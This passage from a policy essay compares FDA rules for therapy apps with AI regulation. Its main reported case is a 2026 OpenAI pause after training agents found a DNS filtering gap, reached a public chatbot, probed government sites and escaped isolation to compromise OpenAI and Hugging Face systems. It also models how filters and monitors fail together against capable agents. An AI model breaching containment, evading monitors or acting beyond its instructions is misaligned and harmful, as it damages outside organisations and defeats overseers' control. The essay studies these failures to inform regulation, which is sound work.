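| Both, but the insurer misses half of what the regulator missed | 15 |
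| Both, with as much overlap as possible | 20 |

The last figure can't exceed 20, because the insurer misses only 20 bad products. Mistakes overlap when both checkers rely on the same weak evidence. An insurer that simply trusted the FDA's reading of the reSET-O trial would have added very little, while ICER added more by examining the dropout figures for itself. A low miss rate isn't enough either, because an insurer that refuses every app, as UnitedHealthcare did, misses no bad ones but blocks all the good ones.

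Cutting the failures from 30 to 6 is a big improvement for useless apps, because each failure wastes a limited amount of money. The same reduction is less reassuring if a single failure could be a disaster. If developers submitted 20 dangerous models and each had an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%.

Since buyers won't provide the second check, governments would have to create one. They could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, or require an evaluator whom the developer can't choose or dismiss. An auditor hired by the company, as in the White House accord, is a weaker check because it doesn't suffer the consequences of missing a danger and may want to be hired again.

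### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The FDA's main review takes place before a product is sold. This timing made sense for Pear's apps because an unsold app harms nobody, but a capable AI model can cause harm before it has any customers.

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) on a search task. The agent's internet traffic should have gone to an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, within a week, had paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports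 that training resumed on October 1.

The chatbot visit was not the only incident. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). Some of these incidents were minor. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys for a Department of Education service but gathered only public data. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked.

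An earlier incident was much more serious. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The safety test itself therefore caused the harm. A failed trial of an insomnia app loses money and leaves some people still sleeping badly, but a trial of a hacking model can damage a company that never agreed to take part.

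Rules that apply only when a company sells or releases a product would have missed all of this. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring a permit before training, which would avoid that gap. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety rules, similarly objects to stopping only once a model reaches a critical level of risk, because the developer already has a dangerous model by then. OpenAI has moved somewhat toward this view. Eight days after the September incident, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets separate controls for research, internal use and release.

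OpenAI had already written a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. Much like the calculation above, it relied on two safeguards. The company had assumed that network restrictions would keep the model off the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network restrictions had a gap. KSL reports that in October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

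Safeguards against a capable agent are less likely to fail independently than a regulator and an insurer reviewing an app. An agent that is good at getting around a network filter may also be good at getting around a monitor, whereas a useless app doesn't look for weaknesses in its reviewers. Suppose half of all escape attempts come from weaker agents, which the filter misses 10% of the time and the monitor 5%. The other half come from stronger agents, which the filter misses 50% of the time and the monitor 35%. The average miss rates are 30% and 20%, but 9% of attempts beat both safeguards, compared with 6% if the safeguards failed independently. Worse, about 97% of the successful attempts come from the stronger agents.

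### Intended use does not limit what a model does

Regulating by intended use works badly for general chatbots because users choose their own purposes. It works even worse for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had not instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and a regulator who read every instruction would have found no mention of it.

Intended use therefore does not work as the main test for capability risk. Regulators can still use it to identify settings where ordinary mistakes cause serious harm, such as hiring or medicine.

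It may be better to limit what a model can access. A model with no internet connection, passwords or payment account can do less damage, whatever anyone intends. A regulator could therefore classify a model together with its tools, so that adding a web browser or access to a company's files would trigger a new review. The weakness, as the September incident shows, is that someone still has to check that the limits on access work.

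### Similarity to an earlier model is a weak argument

The FDA accepted a chain of predicates that ran from addiction to insomnia to anxiety, and the requirement for clinical data kept this from becoming absurd. Similarity to an earlier product proves little, and this lesson applies even more strongly to capable models. Patients may get a useless treatment if an app is less like its predicate than it seems, but a model that differs unexpectedly from its predecessor may have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for.

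OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under rules like those for 510(k) clearance, OpenAI could have compared Astra with an earlier general-purpose model that had much the same purpose and interface, and only testing could have revealed the difference in their ability to find and exploit security flaws.

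Abandoning equivalence altogether would be a mistake, though. Amyx and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 treatment products they studied had received at least one further clearance after a modification, and that the 45 products had 136 authorizations in total. AI developers change their models much more often than that, so requiring a complete new review for every change would be unworkable.

The FDA is considering wider use of predetermined change control plans for generative AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under such a plan, a company describes certain changes in advance and can then make them without a new submission. This works well for changes the company can predict, such as a new language for the same lessons, but poorly for new abilities, which developers often discover only after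 training. Lenz adds that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a company changes a design, but that a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. A sensible compromise would be to reuse evidence about things that haven't changed, but to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities after every substantial update and on a regular schedule.

### Companies still move toward the lightest label

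Akili moved to over-the-counter sales, and Woebot Health kept its main product outside the FDA's category. AI developers have similar reasons to avoid heavier duties, and competition can lead them to weaken their safeguards as well as relabel their products. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

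The lesson holds as a tendency, but OpenAI's later behavior suggests that it has exceptions. The company placed Astra in a category that required stronger safeguards, and it held back its largest planned training run in August, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains. Pear accepted a label with heavy regulatory requirements because it hoped for drug-like prices in return. OpenAI's motives are less clear, but they may include concern about the risks, fear of lawsuits, and embarrassment at having attacked another company.

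These were also OpenAI's own categories. OpenAI classified Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its duties under the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power, so a model below a legal threshold could still face strict internal rules, but OpenAI could change or drop those rules.

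Avoiding regulation also harms different people in the two cases. When a wellness app took customers from Somryst, Pear lost revenue and users may have got a worse treatment. If one AI developer drops its safeguards to catch up with another, people who use neither company's products may suffer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposes limits that all the leading developers would have to meet. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the limit would be or how a company would pass the required check. Even so, it addresses a problem the FDA never solved for Pear, which was that competitors could take its customers without meeting the same requirements.

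### Evidence after release comes too late for some harms

Germany could reasonably list apps before their makers had proved that they helped, because a useless app mostly wasted money and the regulator could remove it later. For AI too, waiting until after release for evidence is appropriate only when the possible harms are slow and reversible.

Studying products after release is slow even where it is suitable. Amyx and colleagues found studies of real-world use for only 26 of the 45 products. They also cite research showing that companies had completed just 55% of post-market studies of high-risk devices within eight to ten years. A model that can attack many systems without guidance could do its damage in an afternoon, long before such a study was finished.

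Monitoring can still help against fast harms if it can stop the system, not just record what happened. A developer could also release a model to a few trusted users first, which limits the damage while the developer looks for problems. But this works only if the developer keeps control of the model.

Persuasion falls somewhere in between. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes mostly drifted back within months, but the result of an election held in the meantime would still stand. A regulator who measured opinions a year later might miss that effect and conclude that little had happened.

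### A released model can outlive its maker

When Pear went bankrupt, the problem was that its apps disappeared. For a dangerous model, disappearance would be a safeguard, so this lesson reverses.

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off, as OpenAI did when it paused tool-based use. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and retrain it to remove its refusals. No recall, bankruptcy or court order will retrieve every copy, so a regulator that wants to review such a model has to do so before the weights are public. Theft can also put weights beyond recall, so security matters even for developers that never publish theirs.

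Published weights would have helped in Pear's case, because a clinic could have kept a harmless treatment running after the company failed. It would be alarming if a model that can attack hospitals stayed available in the same way, so a single rule for or against publishing weights would be wrong in one of these cases.

### The case against the comparison

A critic could fairly say that this comparison is misleading. The therapeutics companies had too few paying customers, so policy had to help useful products reach patients, whereas capable AI has plenty of customers and the policy question is when to hold it back. Remedies proposed for the apps could even be harmful if applied to AI. For example, requiring developers to prove how well a model persuades people would push them to strengthen and document a dangerous ability.

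The evidence differs just as much. A clinical trial estimates an average benefit across patients, but capability risk depends on rare, extreme events and on people or agents that adapt to the safeguards, so an average is of little use to a regulator. Aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI mentions as models for its safety cases, look much more relevant. The therapeutics history also comes mainly from a handful of American startups that ran out of money when interest rates rose. Any lesson general enough to hold despite these differences, such as not trusting labels blindly, hardly needs this history to support it.

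The critic is right about evidence, because sham-controlled depression trials are a poor guide to designing a test for hacking ability. The critic is also right that the sample is small, so the history can show how a category might fail but not how often.

However, the comparison is mainly about how people respond to categories, and much of that doesn't depend on the hazard. Companies describe their products to fit the more lightly regulated category, outsiders read more into a label than its rules support, and people apply evidence about an old version to a new one. All of these happened with treatment apps, and each could happen under the AI laws that governments are now writing. Several of those laws use triggers much like the FDA's, and the EU's "intended purpose" is the plainest example.

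Nuclear power is also an imperfect comparison. A reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and doesn't change overnight because a supplier updated it. Treatment software is closer to AI in these respects. *Certified Safe* similarly acknowledges the challenges drug-style approval would pose for an agency but still argues that it deserves earnest consideration. But the comparison with treatment software misleads anyone who copies the FDA's rules without first asking who bears the harm and when it starts.

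### Therapy chatbots carry both kinds of risk

Like the older apps, a therapy chatbot can fail to help, but it can also do harm through its abilities. The abilities that help are hard to separate from those that harm because therapy is partly persuasion. A program that treats depression with CBT is meant to change what patients believe about themselves. A chatbot that can persuade someone that they are not worthless might also be able to persuade them to stop taking their medication.

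The persuasion study suggests that patients won't reliably protect themselves. Its participants struggled to recognize false claims and rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. They were not psychiatric patients, so the result may not apply directly, but there is little reason to expect people in distress to be better at spotting errors. For much the same reason, according to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians.

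Even a fixed program without advanced AI can do harm. Amyx and colleagues cite an online training program that increased self-harm among people with suicidal thoughts. Such harm is hard to detect without a comparison group, because some people with suicidal thoughts will harm themselves whatever treatment they get. So a good trial tests for harm as well as benefit.

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice that seriously injures one user in 500. In a trial with 200 users, there would be about a two-in-three chance that nobody was injured. If a million people then used the product, about 2,000 would be injured. A company would therefore need a randomized trial to show that patients improve, separate tests in which experts try to provoke dangerous replies, and monitoring after release to catch what both missed. A good result on one shouldn't make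 up for a bad result on another.

Regulators could also divide the work. The FDA could judge whether the finished product treats depression, while an AI agency checked the foundation model for abilities unrelated to therapy, such as hacking. The company could reduce the risk from those abilities by giving the chatbot no access to a web browser or other tools. Both regulators would still have to assess the chatbot's persuasiveness. Shortening and slowing its replies, as in the persuasion study, might make the chatbot less able to mislead patients but also less able to help them.
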